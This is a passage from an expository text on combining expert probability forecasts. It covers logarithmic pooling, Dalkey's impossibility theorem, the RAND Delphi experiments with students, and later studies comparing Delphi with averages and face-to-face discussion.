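
Taking logarithms gives the group's score if event j happens:

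ln Gⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ ln rᵢⱼ + ln C.

The first term on the right is the members' average score. The second, ln C, can't be negative. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean of the same numbers, and the ordinary means of the members' probabilities add up to 1, so the geometric means add up to at most 1 and C is at least 1. The second term equals 0 only when all the members give the same forecast.

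Dalkey stated the result for expected scores, but the algebra holds for each outcome, because C doesn't depend on which outcome occurs. If two forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the geometric means are √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.671 for the event and √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.224 against it. These add up to 0.894, so C is 1/0.894 = 1.118 and the group's probability is 0.671 × 1.118 = 0.75.

| Logarithmic score | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
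|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 0.9 | −0.105 | −2.303 |
| Forecast of 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Average of the two scores | −0.399 | −1.498 |
| Pooled forecast of 0.75 | −0.288 | −1.386 |
| Gain from pooling (ln C) | 0.112 | 0.112 |

A shortcut is to convert the probabilities to odds and take the geometric mean. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 are odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1. The geometric mean of 9 and 1 is 3, and odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 0.75. This is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds, so the method later became known as logarithmic pooling.

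The guarantee is modest, like the ones for quantities. The group scores worse than the member who said 0.9 if the event happens, and worse than the member who said 0.5 if it doesn't. But few members outscore the group over many questions. Seaver (1976), in *Assessment of Group Preferences and Group Uncertainty for Decision Making*, reviewed four studies of forecasts on subjects such as football games, rainfall and stock prices. Only 4 to 13 percent of the individuals did better than the group. In the stock-price study, the pooled forecast of the stock market experts outscored all 98 participants. These groups used the plain average, which has a similar guarantee under the logarithmic score, although the size of the gain depends on the outcome. For the two forecasters above, the plain average is 0.7, which gains 0.29 if the event doesn't happen but only 0.04 if it does.

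### Treating each expert as new evidence

If five experts all give an event a probability of 2/3, the geometric mean of their estimates is 2/3, and it would be the same for fifty experts. This seems to ignore information if the experts had different reasons, because five separate pieces of evidence that each justify 2/3 alone ought to justify more than 2/3 together.

Dalkey's probabilistic approach tries to work out how much more. In principle, an analyst could compile a realism curve for the whole panel by recording how often events happened after each combination of forecasts. But if five experts each use ten different probabilities, there are 100,000 combinations. Dalkey could just about imagine such a record for a few meteorologists who had forecast rain in one place thousands of times. For everyone else he proposed a calculation, which is simplest in odds:

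group odds = D × (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ) / o₀ⁿ⁻¹.

Here oᵢ is the odds from expert i, corrected by that expert's realism curve. The prior odds, o₀, are the odds before anyone has heard from the experts. Each expert's odds already include the prior odds, so multiplying n of them counts the prior n times, and the division removes the extra n − 1. D adjusts for dependence between the experts' forecasts, and equals 1 when the forecasts are independent once we know whether the event will happen.

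For five fully realistic, independent experts and a prior probability of one half, o₀ is 1 and each oᵢ is 2. The group odds are 2⁵ = 32 to 1, a probability of 32/33, or about 0.97. Other assumptions give very different results from the same five forecasts:

| Assumptions | Group odds | Group probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts, prior of 1/2 | 32 | 0.97 |
| All five relying on the same evidence, prior of 1/2 | 2 | 0.67 |
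| Independent experts, prior of 2/3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Independent experts, prior of 0.8 | 1/8 | 0.11 |

In the second row, the last four experts add nothing, so D is 1/16. In the third row, all five only repeat what everyone already believed. In the last row, the event had a probability of 0.8 to begin with, so each expert who says 2/3 has found a reason to lower it, and five independent reasons lower it to 0.11. A facilitator who wrongly assumed a prior of one half would report 0.97.

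The method needs two inputs that the panel doesn't supply, a prior probability and a term for the dependence between experts' forecasts. Dalkey thought that climate records could provide the prior for weather forecasts and that extrapolation could provide it for trends. On most other subjects, the background information is too disorganized for anyone to turn into a probability, which is partly why decision-makers need experts. The dependence term was even harder to estimate, because nobody had studied how strongly experts' forecasts depend on one another. Dalkey also noted that a group can gain more than it would from independent forecasts if its experts tend to disagree unless the event is going to happen, because their agreement is then more informative.

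Dalkey compared each forecaster with the prior by subtracting the score for simply announcing the prior from the forecaster's score. If the dependence terms are small and the members beat the prior on average, the expected advantage of a group of n members is n times their average advantage. Shortfalls are multiplied in the same way when the members do worse than the prior, and Dalkey called this approach "risky".

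A middle course is to treat the experts as more than one source but fewer than five. Seaver describes a method by the statistician Robert Winkler that combines experts' probability distributions by giving each expert a weight. Winkler argued that the weights should add up to 1 if all the experts share the same information, and to the number of experts if their information is completely separate. Applied to log odds with a prior of one half, a total of 1 gives the geometric mean, 2/3. A total of 2 gives odds of 4 to 1, or 0.8, and a total of 5 gives 32/33. Someone still has to judge how much information the experts share, but a moderate guess does less damage than assuming that they share none.

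### The impossibility theorem

Dalkey's remaining approach was axiomatic. He listed the properties that a pooling rule ought to have. *An Impossibility Theorem for Group Probability Functions*, which he had published in 1972, showed that no rule has them all.

Group probabilities should obey the laws of probability, just as each member's do, but averaging can break these laws. Suppose one member gives event A a probability of 0.8 and says that B has a probability of 0.5 if A happens. This member therefore gives "A and B" a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Another member says 0.2 and 0.9, which makes 0.18. The plain averages are 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B if A happens, so the group should give "A and B" a probability of 0.35. But the average of 0.4 and 0.18 is 0.29. Geometric means do multiply correctly, giving 0.27 whether they are taken before or after multiplying. But, as Abramson notes, the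 geometric means for all the possible outcomes don't add up to 1. In the example, the group would give A and "not A" 0.4 each. Rescaling both to 0.5 makes them add up to 1, but then the group's probabilities no longer multiply correctly.

The theorem shows that no cleverer formula escapes. Let r be the list of the members' probabilities for one event, and let G(r) be the group's probability. Dalkey laid down four postulates:

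1. G(r) lies between 0 and 1.
2. G(1 − r) = 1 − G(r), so the group's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1.
3. G(r × s) = G(r) × G(s), where r is the list for A, s is the list for B if A happens, and the multiplication is member by member.
4. G depends on every member's forecast.

The first three make G additive. Let A and B be events that can't both happen, with lists r and s. Neither happens only if A fails, which has the list 1 − r, and B then also fails. Once A has failed, the list for B is s/(1 − r). Therefore

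G(r + s) = 1 − G(1 − r) × [1 − G(s/(1 − r))] = 1 − G(1 − r) + G(s) = G(r) + G(s).

An additive rule that stays between 0 and 1 has to be a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose one member considers an event certain and all the others consider it impossible. The members' probabilities are then 1, 0, 0 and so on, and the group's probability is the first member's weight, w. Multiplying each member's probability by itself leaves it unchanged, so postulate 3 requires w = w², which means w is 0 or 1. The same argument applies to each member, and the weights add up to 1, so one member has all the weight. The only rule that satisfies the first three postulates is therefore to copy that member, which the fourth forbids.

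This kind of inconsistency can cost money. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, imagine a company board that averages its members' probabilities. Half the board gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory 1/3, and the other half reverses these probabilities. Every member thinks the two outcomes are independent. A stockbroker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Every member puts the chance of this at 5/9, so the board accepts. The anvil factory then fails. The stockbroker offers a second bet, which costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The board's average probability for this is 1/2, so it accepts again. It has now paid $38,000 and will get back $37,000 whether or not the balloon factory succeeds. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the stockbroker would have offered a second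 bet that paid if the balloon factory succeeded too, and the board would have lost the same amount.

### A reply to the theorem

The postulates implicitly assume, through their notation, that G depends only on the members' probabilities. If the members give 0.7 to rain and 0.7 to a coup, the group must give both events the same probability. Bordley and Wolff (1981), in *On the Aggregation of Individual Probability Estimates*, called this the context-free assumption and argued that it was unreasonable. Several pooling methods don't make it, including Dalkey's own probabilistic approach, which can turn five forecasts of 2/3 into 0.97 for one event and 0.11 for another if their priors differ.

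Dalkey also objected that methods based on Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, work only if the estimates of all the experts, except at most one, are unrelated to the event. Bordley and Wolff traced this result to his assuming both that the estimates are independent once we know whether the event will happen and that they are independent when we don't. The estimates of two informed experts can't satisfy both assumptions. Suppose two experts are each right two-thirds of the time, for separate reasons, about events with a prior probability of one half. Because both experts' answers depend on the event, they agree on 5/9 of questions (both right on 4/9 and both wrong on 1/9), compared with half if their answers were unrelated. Dalkey's result is therefore no argument against Bayesian pooling, though the practical problems of finding a prior and measuring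 dependence remain.

Dropping the context-free assumption doesn't remove every conflict. Russell and colleagues require the group to update on news as an individual would, which blocks the stockbroker's trick. They show that if the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event, the group can meet this requirement only by copying one member. Any other method that meets it must also use the members' other probabilities. Normalised geometric pooling meets the requirement when it starts from the full list of outcomes. The board faces four outcomes, one for each combination of success and failure, and the pooled probability of each is 1/4. The chance that exactly one factory succeeds is then one half, so the board turns down the first bet and loses nothing.

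But every member of that board put the chance at 5/9, and the group's answer is different. If the facilitator had asked only about "exactly one success" and its opposite, geometric pooling would have given 5/9. The group's answer therefore depends on how finely the facilitator divides the possibilities. This is a weakness of Dalkey's preferred rule, and a facilitator should at least settle the list of outcomes before seeing any forecasts.

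Dalkey thought it would be a pity to give up group probabilities because of his theorem. He compared the case to the old dispute over whether zero is a number, which mathematicians settled with a rule of use: "Treat 0 as a number but don't divide by it." Similarly, he would use group probabilities but avoid calculations that lead to contradictions. For example, a facilitator who needs the probability of "A and B" can have each panelist work it out before pooling, instead of multiplying two group answers. On this view, performance matters at least as much as consistency. Abramson reports that Dalkey later named this attitude the Emerson Principle, after Ralph Waldo Emerson's remark about foolish consistency.

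### Dalkey's choice and later results

Dalkey also preferred the conservative approach for probabilities, where it means pooling forecasts by their geometric mean. This needs only the forecasts, while the probabilistic approach also needs reliable realism curves, a prior and a measure of dependence. He did not know whether anonymity or choosing experts at random reduces dependence. He kept working on the problem and, according to Abramson, showed in 1980 that proper scoring rules make it possible to combine forecasts so that the group does better than any individual, even when the dependence is unknown.

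Later theory has strengthened the case for matching the pooling rule to the scoring rule. Neyman and Roughgarden, in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), give a general method for deriving a pooling rule from a proper scoring rule. Their method yields logarithmic pooling from the logarithmic score and the plain average from the quadratic score, which penalises squared differences. Abramson's survey, which cites nothing later than 1980, already describes both cases, although Neyman and Roughgarden believed that nobody had noted this pairing before.

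"Max-min" in their title means making the worst case as good as possible. The example of 0.9 and 0.5 shows why logarithmic pooling does this under the logarithmic score. The pooled forecast of 0.75 gains 0.112 whether or not the event happens. Any other forecast gives a lower probability to one of the two outcomes and gains less if that outcome happens, so no other rule can guarantee as large a gain.

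*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes plain averaging as far more common in practice and logarithmic pooling as somewhat overlooked, although *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites studies from 2014 and 2021 in which logarithmic pooling performed very well on real data. The two rules differ most when someone gives a forecast close to 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.001 and 0.5 have a plain average of about 0.25, but they pool logarithmically to about 0.03. The extra influence of the extreme forecast helps if that forecaster has strong evidence but is dangerous if they are careless. Under logarithmic pooling, a single forecast of exactly 0 makes the group's forecast 0.

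A panelist can exploit this sensitivity. In the same example, the member who believes 0.5 could report 0.1 and lower the pooled forecast from 0.75 to 0.5. A proper scoring rule discourages this only if the panelist cares more about their own score than about the group's answer. Changing the formula won't solve the problem, because *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2023) proves that, apart from trivial cases, every pooling rule that meets two mild conditions can be manipulated this way.

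Forecasters also sometimes push an averaged probability further towards 0 or 1. The reason is the same as for Dalkey's 32/33. Suppose two fully realistic experts have independent evidence about an event with a prior probability of one half, and both say 2/3. Their average is 2/3, but the event happens 80 percent of the time in such cases. So the average of realistic forecasts can be too close to one half, and moving it from 2/3 to 0.8 corrects this.

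Overconfidence and shared evidence both weaken the case for making the group forecast more extreme than the individual forecasts. If the events that each expert calls 2/3 likely happen only 59 percent of the time, two independent forecasts of 2/3 justify a group forecast of 2/3, and a more extreme one would be less accurate. The right adjustment therefore depends on how realistic the panelists are and how much their information overlaps, and a facilitator can't learn either from a single set of forecasts.

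## The RAND experiments of 1968

Dalkey's guarantees for the median hold for a panel's first answers, so a facilitator gets the benefit of pooling from a single round. Later rounds take more of everyone's time and need a separate justification. In the spring and summer of 1968, Dalkey and five colleagues at RAND ran a series of experiments to test whether feedback makes the median more accurate.

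The researchers paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), to answer almanac questions, such as how many suicides the United States recorded in 1967 or how many women were in the Marines at the end of the Second World War. Dalkey wanted questions that the students couldn't answer from memory but could reason about, with numerical answers that he could check. In a standard session, a group answered twenty questions using only what its members already knew, saw the median and quartiles of its answers, and answered again. About half of the experiments had a separate control group. In the others, the researchers compared each group's answers across rounds. *The DELPHI Method, II* (Brown, Cochran and Dalkey, 1969) contains the material they used.

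In the summary of his 1969 report, Dalkey counted 10 experiments, with 14 groups of 11 to 30 members and about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions. In the main text he counted 11 experiments, with close to 5,000 answers to some 300 questions in each of several rounds. He didn't explain the difference. This section uses the main text's count, but the choice doesn't affect the central result, which covers 11 groups that answered 20 questions each.

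### How often feedback helped

Those 11 groups produced 220 medians. Between the first and second rounds, 89 became more accurate, 80 stayed the same and 51 became less accurate. Dalkey reported that 64 percent improved, but he counted only the 140 medians that changed. Of all 220, 40 percent improved, and this is the figure a facilitator needs when deciding whether to run a second round, since nobody knows beforehand which medians will change.

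If improvement and deterioration had been equally likely, a split as uneven as 89 to 51 would occur less than 1% of the time. That calculation treats every median as an independent trial, although the same students produced twenty of them and a control group usually answered the same questions as its partner. Dalkey's count by group is more reassuring, because none of the 11 groups had more medians that got worse than got better.

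The average gain was small. In Dalkey and Brown's later tabulation of the 1968 control groups, the average log error fell from 1.04 to 1.00. A median that was too low by these amounts would rise from about 35 percent of the true value to about 37 percent. Control groups in the 1969 experiments also gained 4 to 5 percent.

Dalkey thought this figure slightly understated the method's benefit, because many of the first-round medians were already close to the truth and had little room to improve. Any change to a very accurate median was likely to make it worse, so he suggested omitting the second round for such questions if there were a way to identify them.

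### Thinking again without feedback

The students might have improved simply because they had a second try. To test this, Dalkey had one group answer again after 24 hours and another after half an hour, both without seeing the first-round results. Both groups then received the usual feedback before a third round. The 24-hour experiment also had a control group that received feedback before the second round. Each cell below gives the number of medians that improved, stayed the same and worsened.

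| Group | Round one to two | Round two to three |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour group, no feedback until round three | 9, 2, 9 | 6, 8, 6 |
| Its control group, feedback before round two | 8, 7, 5 | 5, 11, 4 |
| Half-hour group, no feedback until round three | 4, 9, 7 | 9, 6, 5 |

Thinking again brought no net gain in the 24-hour group and a small loss in the half-hour group. Only the half-hour group improved after feedback, although Dalkey wrote that both groups showed "definite improvement with feedback". When the 24-hour group later saw its median and quartiles, six answers got better and six got worse.

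Across both groups, 13 of the 29 medians that moved without feedback moved in the right direction, or 45 percent, compared with 64 percent in the main result. The difference favours feedback, but the sample is only 29 medians from two groups of students, and the small RAND experiment of 1964 had found no advantage for feedback. The controls make it less likely that a second try alone explains the improvement, but they don't rule it out.

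### Questionnaires and discussions

Two of the experiments compared questionnaires with discussion. In one, ten graduate students working at RAND as summer consultants formed two groups of five. Each group answered ten questions by discussion and ten by a four-round questionnaire, which members filled in alone in separate cubicles. The groups swapped methods between blocks of questions, so every question was answered by one group through discussion and by the other through the questionnaire.

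The discussions were structured. The students chose a leader at random, listed everything they knew that was relevant to the question, worked out several ways to reach an answer and judged how solid each one was. They looked for a consensus only after that, and reached one on 19 of the 20 questions. They had about two and a half hours for each block of five questions.

The questionnaire median was more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion group's answer on seven. A fair coin comes up heads at least 13 times in 20 tosses about 13 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence by itself. Dalkey acknowledged this, though he noted that one analysis, based on ranks, gave a significant result. He thought the outcome was stronger evidence when considered with other experiments that had similar results.

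In Dalkey's second experiment, 23 students answered 20 questions alone, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. They then split into seven groups of three and one of two, discussed the questions, and each gave a third answer. Dalkey had warned them to guard against the usual faults of discussion. After feedback, the overall median improved on eight questions and got worse on four. After discussion, it improved on nine and got worse on eight. From the first round to the last, it improved on 11 and got worse on nine, so the students would have had a slightly better record if they had stopped before the discussion. But the discussion always came after the feedback, so the students may already have made the easier corrections by then.

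The most lopsided result came from outside RAND, in Campbell's 1966 doctoral dissertation at UCLA. Campbell had graduate students, some with business experience, forecast 16 economic indices over a short period. Some teams used a four-round Delphi procedure, while others could talk freely and work however they liked. Dalkey reports that the Delphi forecasts were more accurate for 13 indices and the others for two. Economic indices tend to move together, though, so a team that judges the general direction of the economy correctly will do well on many of them. Campbell also left the other teams' method undefined, so his result favours an organised procedure over whatever students do on their own, but it doesn't show that anonymity or feedback made the difference.

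Campbell then brought each team together to discuss four or five of the indices and agree on a forecast. Discussion made seven of nine forecasts worse for the two teams that had used Delphi, and six of nine better for the two that had not. Dalkey counted the first result as evidence against discussion. But the Delphi teams had started with better forecasts, so this pattern would also appear if discussion simply brought every team to about the same middling level of accuracy.

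Dalkey concluded that discussion had shown no advantage over a simple statistical summary of separate answers, and that it probably made estimates worse more often than not. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. Dalkey's team at the ARPA CCBS Project made a more modest claim in their proposal of about 1972, crediting anonymous feedback with only "a slight superiority" over meeting face to face.

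### Reasons and other additions

Passing on the panelists' reasons takes the facilitator a lot of work, and the RAND researchers found no sign that it helped. In the experiment with the summer consultants, they circulated reasons along with the statistics after the second round, and the answers were most accurate in round two and got worse after that. That experiment had no comparison group without reasons, so the researchers ran another. In one group, students whose second answers lay outside the first-round interquartile range had to explain them, and everyone saw a summary of the explanations before round three. The control group saw only medians and quartiles. None of the changes was significant, and Dalkey stated flatly that the reasons had not made the estimates more accurate.

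The students had no special knowledge of topics such as the number of telephones in Africa or the number of Marines, so a summary of their reasons was mostly a summary of guesses, or, as Dalkey put it, "piling opinion on opinion". The experiment is therefore poor evidence against sharing reasons in a panel whose members know relevant facts, such as the need to have cranes built to order abroad.

Dalkey's team also asked two related questions along with each main one, hoping the students would consider more of the relevant factors. In one experiment this seemed to help slightly. In another, four medians improved and six got worse with the related questions, while five improved and three got worse without them.

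Asking for ranges looked more promising. In two experiments, students gave a low, middle and high estimate instead of a single number. One group's medians improved on 14 questions and got worse on five, and another's improved on ten and got worse on one. But the first group had seen averages of its estimates instead of medians. Its members tended to guess too low, and the averages were higher than the medians, so they happened to be closer to the truth. When Dalkey and Brown repeated the comparison in 1969 with eight groups, they found no significant advantage. After feedback, the four groups that gave ranges had an average log error of 0.89, against 0.96 for the four that gave single numbers.

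### Which people, and which answers

Averaging gives everyone's answer equal weight, but a facilitator would like to give more weight to the people who know more. Over twenty questions, the best students were wrong by an average factor of about 1.6 and the worst by a factor of about eight. Dalkey then assigned the same answers at random to imaginary students, and their scores were spread almost as widely, which suggested that luck accounted for much of the difference. Ability also played some part, since students' accuracy on the odd-numbered questions correlated at about 0.4 to 0.6 with their accuracy on the even-numbered ones.

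Field of study did not reliably predict how well students estimated. Dalkey had expected science students to be the better estimators, but he reported that humanities students beat them. This was true of the men, whose average score was at the 75th percentile in the humanities and the 44th in the physical sciences. Among the women, the humanities students scored lowest of any field, at the 26th percentile, while the only physical scientist was at the 71st. Dalkey saw the result as further evidence that opinion works differently from knowledge, but such inconsistent results are weak support for that conclusion.

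In several of the 1968 experiments, students rated their confidence or competence on each question, generally on a scale from 1 to 5. *Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts* (Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg, 1964) had already used experts' ratings of their own competence to calculate a consensus. Dalkey expected the students who rated themselves highly to be more accurate than the whole group, but they weren't in any of the experiments. The correlation between self-rating and accuracy ranged from 0.65 in one group to 0.07 in another.

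The same ratings were useful when averaged over the group. When two groups answered the same questions, their average ratings were closely correlated across questions, with a mean correlation of 0.81. The higher a group's average rating for a question, the smaller its error tended to be. Groups could therefore tell easier questions from harder ones, even though individuals were poor judges of whether they knew more than other members.

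Dalkey combined the average rating with the spread of the answers, which he already knew to be related to error. When the average rating was at least 3 and the answers were close together, with a log standard deviation below 0.5, the average log error was 0.14, or about 15 percent. When ratings were equally high but the log standard deviation was 1.5 or more, the average log error was 1.58, a factor of nearly five. He wrote that the significance of this result "can hardly be overemphasized", because it offered a way to estimate the accuracy of each of a panel's answers.

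Dalkey and Brown found that the average self-rating had a correlation of −0.46 with error on almanac questions and −0.60 on short-range predictions. Adding the spread of answers raised the strength of the correlation only to 0.49 and 0.67, so the two measures overlap a great deal. Together they account for about a quarter of the variation in error on almanac questions and a little under half on predictions. That is enough to sort a long list of answers into more and less trustworthy ones, but any single answer could still be badly wrong.

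Brockhoff noted that the students could look through all the questions before rating themselves on any of them. This makes it easier to rank the questions by difficulty, and may have made the self-ratings look better than they otherwise would have. Many applied studies can't present all their questions at once.

### Choosing a subgroup

Dalkey, Brown and Cochran returned to the problem of picking better individuals in *The Delphi Method, III* (1969), and this time they succeeded. *The Use of the Delphi Method Within the Defense Department*, a 1974 study by Eisbernd, a US Air Force major, reports that the subgroup of self-rated experts was substantially more accurate, but only when the experts and the rest each numbered at least seven and the two groups' self-ratings differed by at least one point on a five-point scale.

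The minimum size fits Dalkey's theory. Dropping the less confident half of a panel removes some bad answers but also leaves fewer errors to cancel one another. Two or three self-declared experts would have to be much better than the rest to make up for that. The ARPA CCBS Project team also acknowledged that the correlation between an individual's rating and accuracy is weak, so each group needs several people before a difference between the averages shows up. A panel of ten, which is common in practice, is too small to divide this way.

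### One more fact

In 1969 the researchers tried changing what the students saw between rounds. Dalkey suspected that the median was too strong a target, so they told some students only where their answers ranked in the group. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, found that this worked no better than the usual median and quartiles. Adding one relevant fact to the usual feedback led to a significant improvement, and the students also changed more of their answers.

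Giving groups an extra fact had a clearly larger effect than anything else RAND tried. Dalkey and Brown reported that in one 1969 series, groups that received a fact cut their average log error by 37 percent, from 1.28 to 0.81, or from a factor of 3.6 to about 2.2. The control groups, which received only ordinary feedback, cut theirs by 5 percent, from 1.20 to 1.14. Later facts helped less than earlier ones, and Eisbernd warned that more than one or two might overload the panel.

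The researchers who supplied these facts knew the answers, so they could tell what was relevant. A facilitator running a forecast doesn't know the answer and may pass on a fact that is true and striking but misleading. Even so, the result is a strong reason to put known data in the first questionnaire instead of hoping the panel will supply it.

By about 1972, Dalkey's team thought that the choice between feedback and discussion mattered much less than other factors. In the ARPA CCBS Project proposal, they reported "much larger improvements" from bigger groups, extra information, self-rated subgroups and statistical correction for the tendency to guess too low. They also suggested that face-to-face meetings did poorly because the information people exchange in them has only a minor effect on accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments on added facts, unless people in meetings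 usually exchange opinions.

### From students to experts

Dalkey acknowledged that his subjects differed from the experts who sit on real panels. He said that what the members know is probably the most important factor, and the one an experimenter can control least. Some of his findings don't carry over to expert panels. For example, students who had about 30 seconds for each question did better than those who had 15 seconds, one minute or two minutes. He took this to mean that extra thinking stops helping sooner than people suppose, but he warned against applying the 30-second figure to harder estimates, such as the date of a new technology.

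He also tested whether students would improve with practice. One group learned the true answer after finishing each question. Their individual first answers got better over the session, but the group's median did not. The test covered only twenty questions in one sitting, so it is weak evidence about the effect of years of professional experience.

In May 1969 Dalkey and Brown replaced the almanac facts with events that had not yet happened. They divided 151 UCLA students into eight groups, and each group made twenty forecasts covering periods of a few weeks to about six months. The questions included how many games the St. Louis Cardinals would lose and how long the first astronaut would spend on the surface of the moon. Four groups attempted each of the 40 questions, and the researchers later found usable answers to 32 of them. After feedback, 45 group medians were more accurate, 69 were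 unchanged and 14 were less accurate. Of the medians that changed, 76 percent improved, compared with 60 percent in a set of almanac questions. The average error again fell by only about 4 percent.

Dalkey and Brown also separated the medians that started too low from those that started too high, and the result casts doubt on the almanac experiments.

| Medians that moved | Became better | Became worse |
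|---|---|---|
| Almanac, first median too low | 78 | 32 |
| Almanac, first median too high | 10 | 28 |
| Prediction, first median too low | 31 | 10 |
| Prediction, first median too high | 14 | 4 |

A rising median gets closer to the truth if it started too low and further away if it started too high. If few medians jumped past the truth, the almanac medians rose in 71 percent of cases where they had been too low and 74 percent where they had been too high, so they drifted upwards regardless of where the truth was. Because three-quarters of them had started too low, this drift alone would have improved about 60 percent of them, which is the proportion that did improve. The drift can explain this improvement without supposing that feedback brought out hidden knowledge. Raising every median by a fixed percentage would have had much the same effect, and the 63rd-percentile correction does something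 similar without a second round.

The predictions are better evidence that feedback improves estimates. Their medians moved towards the truth about three times in four, whether they had started too low or too high. Dalkey and Brown had no explanation for the difference between the two kinds of question. With only 32 events, each counted up to four times, the difference could partly be chance.

Most of these predictions were also tests of general knowledge. For example, the students had to predict the value of the French franc in dollars on the first of October. The franc was worth about 20 cents when they made their forecasts, and France devalued it by about a tenth that August, so the answer was 18 cents. The groups were wrong by an average factor of about four. Almost all of this error came from not knowing the current rate, which a currency dealer would have known.

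The researchers' answer key also had a mistake. It gave the number of new homes started in the United States in July 1969 as 1,356,000, which must be an annual rate, since builders started only about 1.5 million homes in the whole year. The researchers recorded a log error of 3.88 for this question, the largest for any question. With a monthly figure, the error would have been about 1.4.

An expert panel would start from the current exchange rate or the latest housing figures and would only have to forecast the change. Its members would probably have read the same reports, so they would be more likely than the students to make the same mistake about that change.

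## Delphi against averages, meetings and markets

Other researchers soon tested Delphi, mostly by giving similar groups the same questions and varying only the method. Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed these experiments in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. Delphi did better than statistical groups, whose members answer once without seeing one another's answers, in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Compared with interacting groups, whose members talk freely and give a joint answer, it did better five times, worse once and equally well twice. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures.

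If Delphi and plain averaging were equally good and the studies were independent, Delphi would win at least 12 of 14 decided contests less than 1 percent of the time. The record against interacting groups is much weaker evidence, because luck alone would produce at least five wins out of six about 11 percent of the time. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) removed from this record two papers that had not measured accuracy on quantitative questions. This left three wins, one loss and two ties, and luck alone would produce at least three wins out of four 31 percent of the time.

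### What a count of wins hides

Seaver describes an experiment by Andrew Van de Ven and Andre Delbecq in which 60 groups of seven people wrote a job description for dormitory counsellors. Van de Ven and Delbecq measured success by counting the ideas and asking the members how satisfied they were. The Delphi groups produced significantly more ideas than the interacting groups, but this result is not evidence about the accuracy of Delphi estimates.

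A count also gives a tiny improvement the same weight as a large one. RAND's groups typically cut their error by about 4 percent after feedback, and a study with that result could count as a full win. The studies also may not be independent, since one laboratory may use the same students and questions for several papers. For example, the upward drift in RAND's almanac medians could make feedback look good in every paper that used those questions.

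Rowe and Wright warned that the typical laboratory version of Delphi differs from the original method, partly because experimenters had not controlled how much the panelists knew or what kind of feedback they received. They thought that a Delphi study run to "ideal" specifications might do better, but experiments on a simplified procedure can't show this. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* (1999), which appeared with the review, adds that there were few validation studies and that these often left out the relevant conditions. Yet Häder (1996), in *Zur Evaluation der Delphi-Technik*, cites an estimate that researchers had already carried out about 1,500 Delphi studies by 1979.

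Woudenberg's earlier review, from 1991, was less favourable. According to Graefe and Armstrong, it found only a slight advantage for Delphi over unstructured discussion. Rowe and Wright were themselves more sceptical that year in *Delphi: A reevaluation of research and theory*, which they wrote with Bolger. Groups can do worse than their members' knowledge would allow, for instance because people conform, and psychologists call this process loss. Discussion can also lead a group to an answer that none of its members would have reached alone, which is called process gain. The three argued that Delphi reduces process loss only a little and that its usual feedback is too meagre to allow any process gain, so the benefit and the drawback cancel out.

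### Bankers in Kiel

Brockhoff, unlike most of the other experimenters, tested people on the field they worked in. In 1973 he recruited 32 employees of banks in Kiel, Germany, and assigned them at random to groups of five, seven, nine and eleven. Each group first took part in a five-round Delphi study on computer terminals. At a later session its members met face to face, wrote down private estimates, and then discussed each question to try to reach a unanimous answer. Absences reduced the discussion groups to four, seven, eight and ten.

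The questions concerned banking, share prices and foreign trade. Half were about facts that were about six months old, and half called for forecasts, mostly no more than six months ahead. Brockhoff measured error as a share of the true value, so an error of 0.2 means an answer was 20 percent too high or too low. On facts, Delphi had an average error of 0.127 in the third round, against 0.167 for discussion. On forecasts, discussion did better, with an error of 0.162 against 0.209 for Delphi. Seaver called this the most realistic study available and took it as evidence against using Delphi for forecasting.

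The bankers' estimates before any feedback or discussion change how the result can be interpreted. The starting errors below are averages of Brockhoff's figures for the four groups, calculated the same way he averaged the final errors.

| | Error at the start | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, Delphi (round three) | 0.192 | 0.127 |
| Facts, discussion | 0.164 | 0.167 |
| Forecasts, Delphi (round three) | 0.247 | 0.209 |
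| Forecasts, discussion | 0.126 | 0.162 |

On forecasts, the bankers' starting error was about half as large in the discussion sessions as in the Delphi sessions, although nearly all the same people took part in both. Brockhoff had drawn the questions at random for each group and never gave a group the same question twice, so the discussion sessions probably had easier forecasts. The bankers also had some practice by then. Discussion raised the error by 29 percent, while Delphi lowered it by 15 percent, so the discussion groups finished with the smaller error only because they had started with a much smaller one.

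This doesn't prove that Delphi was the better method, because estimates that start close to the truth have little room to improve, as Dalkey had noted. Brockhoff also seems, from his descriptions, to have calculated the starting errors slightly differently for the two methods. But his study is much weaker evidence against Delphi than it appears from the final figures.

On facts, Brockhoff's comparison makes Delphi look better than it was because it uses round three, which had the lowest error. By round five the error on facts had risen back to 0.180, worse than the discussion groups' result. The error on forecasts stayed at about 0.21 from round two onwards. The differences between rounds were not statistically significant, and Brockhoff concluded that there was no reason to go past round three. A facilitator has to decide when to stop without knowing the answers, so a fair comparison would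 use a round fixed in advance.

Both methods may have been less accurate than simply forecasting that each quantity would keep its current value. Brockhoff calculated the average relative difference between each quantity's value at the time of the session and its eventual value, which ranged from 0.042 to 0.098 depending on the group. If those averages reflect the usual size of the changes, a no-change forecast would have been about twice as accurate as either kind of group.

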